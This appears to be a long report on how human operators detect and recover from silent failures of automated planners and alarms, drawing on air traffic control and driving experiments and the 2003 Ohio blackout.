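The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed the same throughout, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching what it missed. They detected 33 per cent of these malfunctions, against 82 per cent for participants whose routine varied in reliability.

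Participants monitored the automated routine less closely when it performed consistently than when it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. This is probably because participants who had just seen the routine miss several malfunctions kept checking. Operators of a well-engineered planner also work with consistent automation, but it is far more reliable than anything in the experiment.

Participants detected failures very well when watching the systems was their only task, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They did worse when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. An employer who uses the time saved by a planner to give each controller more aircraft or a second sector, rather than more time to supervise, creates the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found poor monitoring.

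### Controllers with an imperfect conflict aid

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers, whereas the 1993 participants weren't working controllers. They simulated Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and keep themselves apart from other aircraft. Controllers would manage the overall flow and step in only if separation fell below a set value. The controllers in the study had a decision aid that detected conflicts between aircraft.

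In the first of two experiments, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better manually than with the aid. Their training and experience did not prevent this, even though the task was one that controllers do every day.

The finding rests on that one conflict, so each controller contributed very little data. This is hard to avoid, because staging many failures teaches participants to expect them. The simulation also gave controllers an unfamiliar role, with pilots responsible for separation. Still, the study comes closer than most to a silent failure in a control room, because the controllers could find the conflict only by looking at the traffic themselves.

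In one study, Metzger and Parasuraman found that an automated aid lowered workload and improved performance as long as it worked. An evaluation that tests a planner only while it is working will therefore show these benefits but miss the harm when it fails.

In 2011 and 2012, aircraft in Swedish airspace lost separation, or controllers detected the conflict very late, even though the conflict detection tool was working as designed. To explain these events, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) ran an eye-tracking study in the field, reported in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*. A controller can scan the radar picture for conflicts or examine the possible conflicts that the tool lists, some of which involve flights not yet on the radar. Time spent on the list leaves less time for scanning. The researchers suggested that this trade-off might explain the events,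 and described the issue as far from resolved.

A conflict tool may take attention away from the traffic even when it reduces the total amount of work, because controllers also have to look at its list. This mechanism differs from complacency, since the controllers may have been busy throughout and checking the tool's suggestions conscientiously.

### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of properly examining the evidence. It can lead to errors of omission or commission. Experimenters have mostly studied errors of commission, because accepting bad advice leaves a record.

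Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested such aids in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students had to identify faults such as a leaking valve and order the right repair. A control group worked without help. A second group received an automated diagnosis, a third received a diagnosis and a list of actions, and a fourth had an aid that would also carry out the whole repair once they confirmed it. To verify a diagnosis, participants usually had to open two to four readings by mouse click, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds.

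In two earlier studies with a similar set-up, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked the readings that would have exposed the error, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip the check. Only a minority of participants who looked at all the necessary readings still made the error. On this evidence, automation bias is largely complacency at the moment of decision, since people don't open contrary information that is one click away.

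Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggested that some people see contradictory information and consciously discount it, while others look at it without taking it in. In air traffic control, the second kind of failure also occurs with warnings. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* tracked the gaze of 26 participants and recorded 109 cases in which someone looked at a warning without seeing it, and 108 in which they did not notice it at all. An eye-tracker can therefore show that an operator looked at a wrong value, but not that the operator registered it. The study also trained software to use gaze patterns to tell the types of failure apart, and its best model was right 74 per cent of the time. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) worked on the same problem for digital towers, where controllers watch an airport on screens and increasingly complex displays make warnings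 harder to detect.

The evidence is mixed on whether more automation makes automation bias worse. Manzey and colleagues expected it to, but found the bias at every degree of automation they tested. They also describe research that found a difference. In a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail did worse with an inaccurate aid than with none, and worse still when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the ice. But in a 2002 study by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, people spent longer checking the diagnoses of an aid that would act unless they vetoed it than those of an aid that only gave advice. The veto had a fixed time window, so the two groups were under different time pressure, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

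The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held a favourable view of AI. In a control room, that effort may mean opening another window or telephoning a neighbouring centre.

### Rerouting aircraft with a poor tool

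An experiment for the FAA found spare capacity useful in a task close to the one SMART's reviewers do, although the results above seem to offer little hope that it helps. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 volunteers from the agency's technical centre to reroute aircraft around bad weather. None had experience with traffic-management tools, and the session took about two and a half hours.

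Each volunteer worked through 10 scenarios, with four minutes in each to reroute five flights. Weather had closed one of seven routes. The volunteers had to pick the best of the other six, using a score that combined weather, congestion in two control centres and delay. They could call up the figures for any route, but had to wait three seconds for them to appear. In eight scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three, and the figures for the recommended routes appeared immediately.

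The researchers varied two things that bear on silent failure:

- Reliability. A good tool offering one route picked the best one for four flights out of five. A poor tool never offered the best, and its single recommendation was the second or third best of the six.
- Workload. Volunteers also had to report overloaded sectors and deal with messages. A low-workload scenario had eight of these interruptions and a high-workload one had 20.

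Scores were lowest when the tool was poor and workload was high. When workload was low, the poor tool lowered scores less. If there were no real interaction, one at least this strong would appear about 2 times in 100 (F = 7.24, p = 0.018). Woroch and colleagues concluded that volunteers with time to spare looked at the alternatives themselves, while busy volunteers had to accept what the tool offered.

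The timetable makes this plausible. Four minutes for five flights leaves 48 seconds each, and looking up all six open routes takes 18 seconds in waiting time alone. Interruptions arrive every 12 seconds on average when there are 20 in four minutes, and every 30 seconds when there are eight, which is long enough to check every route for a flight.

The volunteers' own ratings are less clear. At the end of the session, they rated themselves more likely to use a suggested route when busy (6.6 out of 10) than when not busy (4.8). But their ratings after each flight of how far they had relied on the tool averaged 5.16 under high workload and 5.14 under low, a difference that was statistically significant but negligible. Counting the alternatives each volunteer opened would test the explanation more directly.

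Bad recommendations did only modest harm. In the scenarios with a tool, the averages that Woroch and colleagues plot all fall between 3,950 and 4,300 points, so the worst combination lowered the score by at most about 8 per cent. This is partly because even a bad recommendation was a safe route, only slower or more crowded. Their tests compare a poor tool with a good one, so they don't show whether busy people would have done better with no tool.

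Half the volunteers received three extra training slides explaining when to trust the tool. They scored no better than the others at low workload but clearly better at high workload. The untrained volunteers said they relied on the tool about equally whether it was good or poor, even though a screen after every scenario showed them which routes would have scored higher. Seeing the tool's mistakes was apparently not enough for them to predict when it would make others.

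Telling operators only how reliable an aid is may not help them much. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2002 laboratory study by Douglas Wiegmann in which some people who knew that an aid was 80 per cent reliable agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If there are two possible answers and a person rejects a random fifth of the aid's answers, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent if they accept every answer. Overruling the aid improves accuracy only if the person has some information about when it is wrong.

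### Choosing a route and watching for a fault

The rerouting result and the complacency results are compatible because the two tasks place different demands on people. Volunteers rerouting flights had to make a decision every time, so the task drew their attention to the tool's advice. They could get directly comparable figures for the other routes in three seconds, and the researchers had told them that the tool's quality would vary.

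When a conflict aid misses a conflict, the controller gets no recommendation that would prompt them to check the traffic. The traffic looks the same as it did a minute ago, and the controller will notice the conflict only if they happen to project the right two tracks. If the aid has worked for months, they have no particular reason to do that.

The experiments also changed workload in different ways. Woroch and colleagues reduced the side tasks and left the rerouting to the volunteer, so the time saved went to the rerouting decision. An automatic aid removes part of the main task, and the operator doesn't have to spend the time saved on checking the aid. The controllers in the Free Flight simulation had a lower workload with a reliable aid, but an inaccurate aid made them worse at finding the particular conflict. In both lines of research, people did better with fewer competing tasks. Volunteers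 with few interruptions coped well with a poor tool, and participants whose only job was monitoring caught the malfunctions that others missed.

In a single shift, a specialist who reviews reroutes may have to decide whether to accept proposals and also notice when a frozen weather feed has stopped them for one region. A quiet day leaves more time for each decision, but it is also when a lack of proposals seems most normal. A trial that counts how many bad proposals people reject measures only how well they make those decisions.

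### Evidence from working controllers

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 20 professional controllers from the French civil aviation school in Toulouse handled dense traffic for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. They had a full set of automated tools for the first eight minutes, ordinary tools for the next eight, and the full set with faults for the last eight.

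One of the tools resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds, and marked the labels of those aircraft with a clock symbol to show the controller that it was doing so. In the last phase, it flagged aircraft as managed but left their conflicts unresolved. This is a severe form of silent failure because the controller sees a sign that the tool is handling the conflict. Another tool displayed incoherent conflict predictions, which are easier to question because something on the screen makes no sense.

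The study was designed to relate brain activity to performance, and it found the two closely related after discarding three controllers' corrupted data. It is a poorer guide to how often people notice a false label, because its performance index didn't count the false labels each controller caught. The index combined an expert's rating, the controller's self-rating and the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question every minute. Every controller also went through the phases in the same order, so any difference in the last eight minutes could come from the faults or from having already worked for 16 minutes.

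*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control based on interviews and observation, gives a more favourable picture. It found that the work is safe even though controllers' existing tools are not always dependable. Controllers learn when they can trust a tool, and what to do when they can't, from daily use and from colleagues on the same watch, whereas the FAA's trained volunteers learned this from three slides.

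Familiarity with a tool protects operators against weaknesses that recur. A controller who has seen a tool raise a needless alert every time a certain flight turns can learn to expect it. Operators have no such chance to learn about a clock that has been running for 100 hours or a server thread that has stopped for the first time. Knowing a tool's ordinary faults may even make it easier to explain away an unusual one.

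### Students, volunteers and short sessions

Much of the evidence comes from novices. For *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, researchers at the University of Western Australia had 204 students handle simulated air traffic. Researchers can't recruit that many qualified controllers, so they have to choose between many novices and a few experts. The FAA's follow-up to its rerouting experiment compared ways of training people to use the tool, but it had only eight volunteers, who were also novices.

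Studies that use novices probably make automation bias look stronger than it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of people working with AI advice, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no knowledge or stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the expert studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. Controllers have a strong incentive, but it does not restore attention after hours of watching, and controllers in the Free Flight simulation still did worse with an imperfect aid.

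Error rates also differ between populations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how people at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public identified aircraft from pictures with AI advice. Participants abandoned their own answer for wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it does not show how either group would react to an aid that stopped giving advice.

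*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, reports mixed findings in earlier research on whether time pressure increases automation bias. The effect may depend on the task. That would fit the rerouting experiment, where lack of time mattered because the remedy was to look at more routes.

Short sessions bias the results in the other direction. If a planner fails silently once in 5,000 hours, a two-hour session has a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing a natural failure, so experimenters have to plant one, and usually several. A participant who sees a failure in the first half-hour has reason to expect another, whereas a controller may work for years without seeing one. Manzey and colleagues found that a single failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct performance does, so laboratory participants are probably more watchful than operators who have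 never seen their planner fail.

A laboratory detection rate such as 33 per cent cannot predict performance in a particular control room, because participants' lack of expertise and incentive lowers the rate and frequent failures raise it. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. People find it harder to catch a machine's omissions when other tasks compete for their attention. This holds for participants at a desktop flight simulator and, if the Swedish researchers' explanation is right, for controllers at work.

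## How much time is left to detect a failure and take over

An operator who notices that a planner has failed has done only the first part of the job. They still have to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out, and the response has to take effect before anyone is hurt. All of this must fit into the time budget, which runs from the moment the planner should have given a warning to the moment of harm:

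detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to harm.

Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, divide recovery in much the same way. They wrote for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and drew on interviews with about 30 staff at European control centres. They add a final check, because staff whose first response fails need time to try another. They also point out that automation leaves people less time to deal with a fault, because it brings faster processing and denser traffic.

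In their account, controllers deal with the effect of a fault on the traffic while engineers find and repair the cause. This saves time, because a controller can turn two aircraft apart without knowing why no alert appeared. But the controller needs to know soon afterwards whether one alert failed or all of them did, since a second pair of aircraft may also be in conflict.

### Two aircraft flying head-on

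The two airliners in the earlier example, now at the same altitude, fly straight towards each other at 450 knots each and close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute. The harm to prevent is the loss of the five-mile separation minimum, which happens 20 seconds before they would meet. A two-minute warning of that loss has to come when the aircraft are 2 × 15 + 5 = 35 miles apart, and a 20-minute warning when they are 305 miles apart.

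The controller can't use all of that time, because a turn needs distance to take effect. If one aircraft turns by an angle θ when the two are R miles apart, and the other holds its course, the closest they come is

R × sin(θ/2).

For a 30-degree turn this is about 0.26R, so the aircraft must turn while they are still at least 19.3 miles apart. They reach that distance 57 seconds before they would lose separation.

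| | Two minutes' warning | 20 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance apart at the warning | 35 miles | 305 miles |
| Time until separation is lost | 2 min | 20 min |
| Latest distance for a 30-degree turn by one aircraft | 19.3 miles | 19.3 miles |
| Time left before that turn | 1 min 3 s | 19 min 3 s |

The formula treats the turn as instantaneous. An airliner banked at 25 degrees takes about 26 seconds to turn 30 degrees at this speed, so the real limit is closer to 50 seconds than 63. In that time the controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution and transmit it, and the pilot has to hear it, read it back and start the turn. Turning both aircraft 30 degrees to the right reduces the necessary distance to 10 miles and adds 37 seconds, but requires a second instruction.

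With 20 minutes' warning, one aircraft turning two degrees would be enough to avoid the conflict. The controller also has time to phone the neighbouring sector, and to try again if the first solution fails. But the forecast is less certain that far ahead. An aircraft flying 10 knots faster than predicted will be more than three miles from its predicted position after 20 minutes, so some of these early warnings concern conflicts that would never have happened.

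### How a silent failure uses up the time

A silent failure delays the response but doesn't change how fast the aircraft approach each other. If Conflict Probe stops without anyone noticing and Conflict Alert still works, the controller may not learn of a conflict until two minutes before it happens. By then, 18 of the 19 usable minutes have passed with nothing unusual on the screen.

If Conflict Alert has failed too, the controller has to find the conflict by scanning the radar picture. Suppose that they look at each pair of tracks once every S seconds, and need h seconds to deal with a conflict once they have seen it. The chance that they look at the right pair in time is

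(63 − h) / S,

up to a maximum of 1. If h is 30 seconds and S is two minutes, the chance is 33/120, or about 28 per cent. Looking twice as often doubles it to 55 per cent. Both figures are probably too high. Controllers usually act before an alert sounds, so the conflicts left for the alert to catch are mostly ones they have already overlooked, and whatever hid the conflict from them two minutes earlier may still be hiding it.

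Having more time before harm occurs helps only if something prompts the operator to look for a failure. In 2003, control-room staff in Ohio took 88 minutes to realise that their alarms had stopped working.

Automation can also use up the time available for a takeover by compensating for a fault. Suppose a tank springs a leak and an automatic controller keeps the level constant by opening the inlet valve a little further every minute. If the valve is fully open after 40 minutes and the tank then takes five minutes to run dangerously low, an operator watching only the level has at most five minutes to detect the leak and take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully, because a gradual failure is harder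 for the person monitoring them to see.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

A 30-second allowance for dealing with a conflict assumes that the controller already knows the traffic. Someone who has been supervising a machine may need much longer, because awareness and skill fade when people stop doing a task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked mainly on process industries such as chemical plants, explained how years of monitoring can erode an operator's control skills. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now control like a novice. They have to wait to see the effect of each adjustment, and if the process responds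 oddly, they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsiness is to blame. They are also taking over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Knowledge of the current situation fades much faster. According to Bainbridge, operators mostly keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than a set of readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Controllers who have been watching the screen throughout already know something about the situation. But even a tenth of that preparation would take at least a minute and a half, and a controller with two minutes' warning has only about a minute before the turn must start.

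Bainbridge matched the response to the speed of the failure. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down by hand. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. A head-on conflict two minutes away is in between, because aircraft can't stop in mid-air but controllers practise the response by issuing turns all day. They lose that practice if a planner issues the turns instead.

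In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They varied how much control the participants kept, and then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control participants kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

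Endsley and Kiris thought operators most likely lost awareness because they went from actively working out answers to passively taking in the machine's. This differs from complacency, in which an operator looks at the screen too seldom. On their account, even an operator who watches faithfully can be slow to take over, because watching an answer appear doesn't give the same understanding as producing it. The experiment links low awareness to slow decisions but doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, a planner that has made every decision for an hour would be expected to produce both.

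### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

If keeping some control preserves awareness, each further step of automation should make recovery harder. The psychologist Christopher Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which, as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, people perform better and have less work while the automation functions, but their performance suffers more when it fails.

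A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 studies that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. The studies measured performance in incompatible ways, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each study and calculated how closely the order of performance followed the order of automation. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no relation. It averaged 0.51 across 16 studies for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine studies for performance after a complete breakdown. In five of those nine, recovery tended to be worse with more automation.

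Recovery seemed to suffer most when automation moved from gathering and analysing information to selecting an action. Among the studies that included this shift, tau averaged 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second average comes from only two studies, both by the Berlin group that ran the life-support experiments with engineering students. Tau also uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. A tau of −0.34 could mean that people took one second longer to recover or one minute longer, and a time budget depends on the length of that delay.

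Few of the 18 studies tested experts. One that did, the Free Flight experiment with qualified controllers, counted as a zero in the meta-analysis. The controllers were worse at detecting the crucial conflict with the faulty aid, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. Eight licensed nuclear crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. A computerised system helped them carry out plant procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from fully manual. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew were expected to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect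 predicts that it falls. The expected changes in workload and in performance after the failure did not appear.

Jamieson and Skraaning had argued two years earlier that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. On that view, a trade-off found among students doing a desktop task can't be used to predict what a nuclear crew will do.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because a valve in the plant had failed, not the system that supported the operators. A support system that keeps working should help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more capable one should help more. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, which could not go on to the next step of the procedure. At least one prominent defender of the effect agreed with them that many real automation failures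 look like this.

The objection is still reasonable for silent failures, even if the answer is right. A procedure that halts at a step gives the crew something to notice. The experiment included nothing like a planner that keeps giving plausible but wrong advice, so its result is weak evidence about the failures that are hardest to detect.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure awareness. At the end of each scenario, the operators rated how important plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The researchers responded that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so the operators were not recalling an isolated event. Still, a time budget depends on what the operator knows at the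 moment of failure, which a questionnaire at the end can't measure.

Eight crews are weak evidence that an effect doesn't exist. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data with two further scenarios from the same series of experiments, and again found no significant effect on response time or performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect if there was one. This is a good answer to the objection about sample size, but it doesn't address the objection about what failed.

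Wickens and colleagues also noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because unfamiliar automation might have prompted them. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work, while Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open.

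Differences between the settings may explain much of the gap. Three licensed operators can check one another's reading of the plant, unlike a student working alone at a desk. Following a written procedure also keeps people thinking about the plant even when a machine carries out some of the steps, whereas someone using a route planner has no procedure to follow. Every scenario contained the same kind of fault, so the crews may have been expecting it by the fourth, though Jamieson and Skraaning report that many did not find or reuse the obvious remedy. The two camps also disagree about how busy the crews were, which matters because people supervise automation worse when other tasks compete for their attention.

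More recent work suggests that degree of automation is too simple a measure when an operator has several aids at once. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in simulated air traffic control had a basic aid that highlighted aircraft in possible conflict and a second aid that did more of the task. The highlighting helped people notice when only the second aid failed, but more of them missed the failure when the highlighting failed, apparently because they relied on it to tell them where to look. A controller with both Conflict Probe and Conflict Alert may likewise be safer than with one tool as long as the simpler one works.

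Current evidence suggests that recovery will be slower when the planner chooses the action, a single operator supervises it alongside other work, and the planner itself fails. The nuclear experiment is a reason not to assume this for every crew and task. Neither that experiment nor the meta-analysis shows that a crew can recover from a silent planner failure within a particular number of seconds.

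### Silent failures in automated driving

Driving experiments provide timings in seconds, which the control-room literature mostly lacks. A partially automated car (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Most research on this handover concerns cars that prompt the driver to take control. In a silent failure, the car gives no prompt because it has not detected the hazard or has planned a path into it.

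*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on silent failures. In one, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more after a lane-keeping system failed silently. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than drivers who had been in manual control.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether displays could help. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers each met six silent failures on an urban route. Some hazards were in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out. Others were hidden until late, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board, though drivers could see the board earlier as a clue. Drivers had around 10 seconds between the first sight of the hazard or clue and the collision.

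The windscreen display differed between groups:

- One group had no extra information.
- A second saw coloured boxes around every object the car had detected. In a failure, the box around the hazard was missing.
- A third saw a green line for the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds. In a failure, the line ran into the hazard.
- A fourth saw both the boxes and the line.

Drivers took control in 186 of the 218 scored events and never did in the other 32, or about 15 per cent. On average they had 1.1 seconds left before the collision when they took over, so they had used about nine of their 10 seconds. Even if that average counts the 32 missed events as zero, the drivers who did respond had only about 1.3 seconds left. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned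 the wheel or pressed the brake, and skipped the rest of the event, so the study counted a takeover as successful if it began before the collision, even though some of those drivers might still have hit something.

Drivers had about a second more time when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than during the day.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over or how early. Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which the displays raised drivers' awareness and higher awareness went with more takeovers. But the drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to remember having been alert, so the success may have raised the rating. The study is also inconsistent about darkness, with higher awareness at night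 in its discussion but lower awareness in its statistics.

The boxes raised awareness most. Showing the planned path, with or without the boxes, raised trust in the car by 16 to 21 points compared with no display (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). Extra trust without a demonstrable gain in takeovers is a bad result for a car that had just failed to see a hazard, because a driver who trusts the car more has less reason to look for the missing box.

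These drivers were probably more prepared for a failure than people on a real road, because they had practised one silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single session. They also had an easier job than controllers once they noticed the hazard, because a driver can start to avoid a collision by moving one foot, while a controller has to speak to a pilot, who then has to turn the aircraft.

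Drivers can also compare the display with the road through the windscreen, so they can notice when a pedestrian has no box. An en route controller sees the traffic only on a screen, and if the planner and the screen take their data from the same faulty source, the two will match. Showing the planner's picture of the situation would then give the controller another display to watch but nothing to check it against.

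## Checking that the planner and its alarms are still running

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the software that warned control room operators of changes on the grid failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The operators did not recognise the failure for 88 minutes. By then three main transmission lines had shut down. A blackout began to spread 24 minutes later and affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario.

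Two official investigations reconstructed the events of that afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the fuller timeline. NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, published its findings three months later.

### How the alarms stopped in Ohio

FirstEnergy's computers collected readings from power stations and substations, and an alarm program alerted operators when a switch changed state or a reading crossed a limit. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The company's later analysis suggests that the program stalled while processing a single alarm, and that new data piled up until the program's input buffers overflowed. The rest of the system mostly kept working, so live readings reached the operators' displays, operators could control equipment, and neighbouring companies received accurate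 data.

At 14:41 the server running the stalled alarm program failed. A standby server took over its programs and failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the computer support staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The startup checks showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The support staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through, and first learned of the problem at 15:42, when an operator told them.

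FirstEnergy's automatic monitoring worked, but it covered the servers and not the alarm function. It alerted the support staff, who did not tell the control room. According to NERC, even perfect communication between the two groups would have left a 40-minute gap, because the support staff did not know of the alarm failure before the second server failed at 14:54.

The operators also had clues. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The lack of alarms was another clue, because NERC's investigators would have expected scores of routine alarms in those 90 minutes, which means at least 40, or about 27 an hour. If alarms came at random and the prior chance of a dead alarm program was 1 in 10,000, a failure would have been the more likely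 explanation after about 21 minutes without an alarm. Real alarms come in bursts, so it would have taken longer, but probably less than 88 minutes.

The 88 minutes run from the last valid alarm to the first evidence that an operator had recognised the fault. One operator's log has an entry timed 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later.

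### Calls that the screens seemed to contradict

People outside the control room could see that something was wrong, and they telephoned.

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | Response in the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility | The Star–South Canton line, which the two companies shared, had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators had seen nothing at their end |
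| 15:19 | American Electric Power | Equipment at the site confirmed the event | No alarms, so no problem |
| 15:35 | A power station, then another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes; fault recorders starting up | Something was wrong, but on somebody else's system |
| 15:36 | The regional coordinator | Losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload another line | Hanna–Juniper had already failed four minutes earlier |
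| 15:42 | Perry nuclear plant, for the second time | Voltage still swinging, and doubt that the plant could stay connected | In the same minute, an operator told support staff that nothing was updating |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew | A tree had caused a fault on the Eastlake–Juniper line | Confusion, because the screen showed power flowing there; the fault was on Hanna–Juniper nearby |

The operators checked each report against their alarm list, which had failed. The live switch positions were still on other displays, but the Task Force found that an operator compared a caller's report with them only after American Electric Power said the shared line had disconnected for good. The missing alarms also made correct evidence elsewhere less convincing. A minute after FirstEnergy's second denial, American Electric Power decided to treat its own recorder's reading as a "fluke".

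Three lines failed during this period because each touched a tree that had grown too tall. Harding–Chamberlin failed at 15:05 and Hanna–Juniper at 15:32, and Star–South Canton failed for the last time at 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, but each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The amount of demand that operators needed to cut grew as time passed. The Task Force's modelling suggests that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the line whose loss set off the wider collapse. By 15:46 operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts, and even that may have been too late. NERC estimated that they would have needed to cut 2,000 megawatts after the loss of the Star–South Canton line. FirstEnergy's total load that afternoon was about 12,000 megawatts.

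An alert at 14:15 that the alarms had failed would have given the operators 50 minutes before the first line failed. That might not have been enough, because they would have had to scan many separate displays by hand, without a wall map of the network, and the company had no effective plan for cutting demand quickly. Even after 15:42 they never formally declared an emergency. Still, NERC lists the lack of any way to detect an alarm failure among the causes without which the blackout would not have happened.

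### Two faulty tools at the regional coordinator

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, an organisation that watches the grid across several companies' territories. It had a planner of its own, made of two programs. A state estimator turned raw measurements into a consistent picture of the network every five minutes, and a contingency analysis then calculated which lines would overload if another line or power station failed. MISO regarded both as still under development. They were out of action for most of the afternoon:

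1. At 12:15 the state estimator's solution disagreed badly with the measurements, because its model showed a disconnected line in Indiana as in service.
2. An analyst switched off the five-minute trigger to investigate, corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00. The analyst forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.
3. Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had disconnected at 14:02, and the model still showed it as in service.
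4. At 15:09 a MISO operator told the engineer, wrongly, that Stuart–Atlanta was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to solve the model on that basis.
5. The estimator worked again at about 15:40, and both tools were back on automatic at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

The program flagged the large error in the first failure, but the second failure was silent because a program that nobody has started produces no error message.

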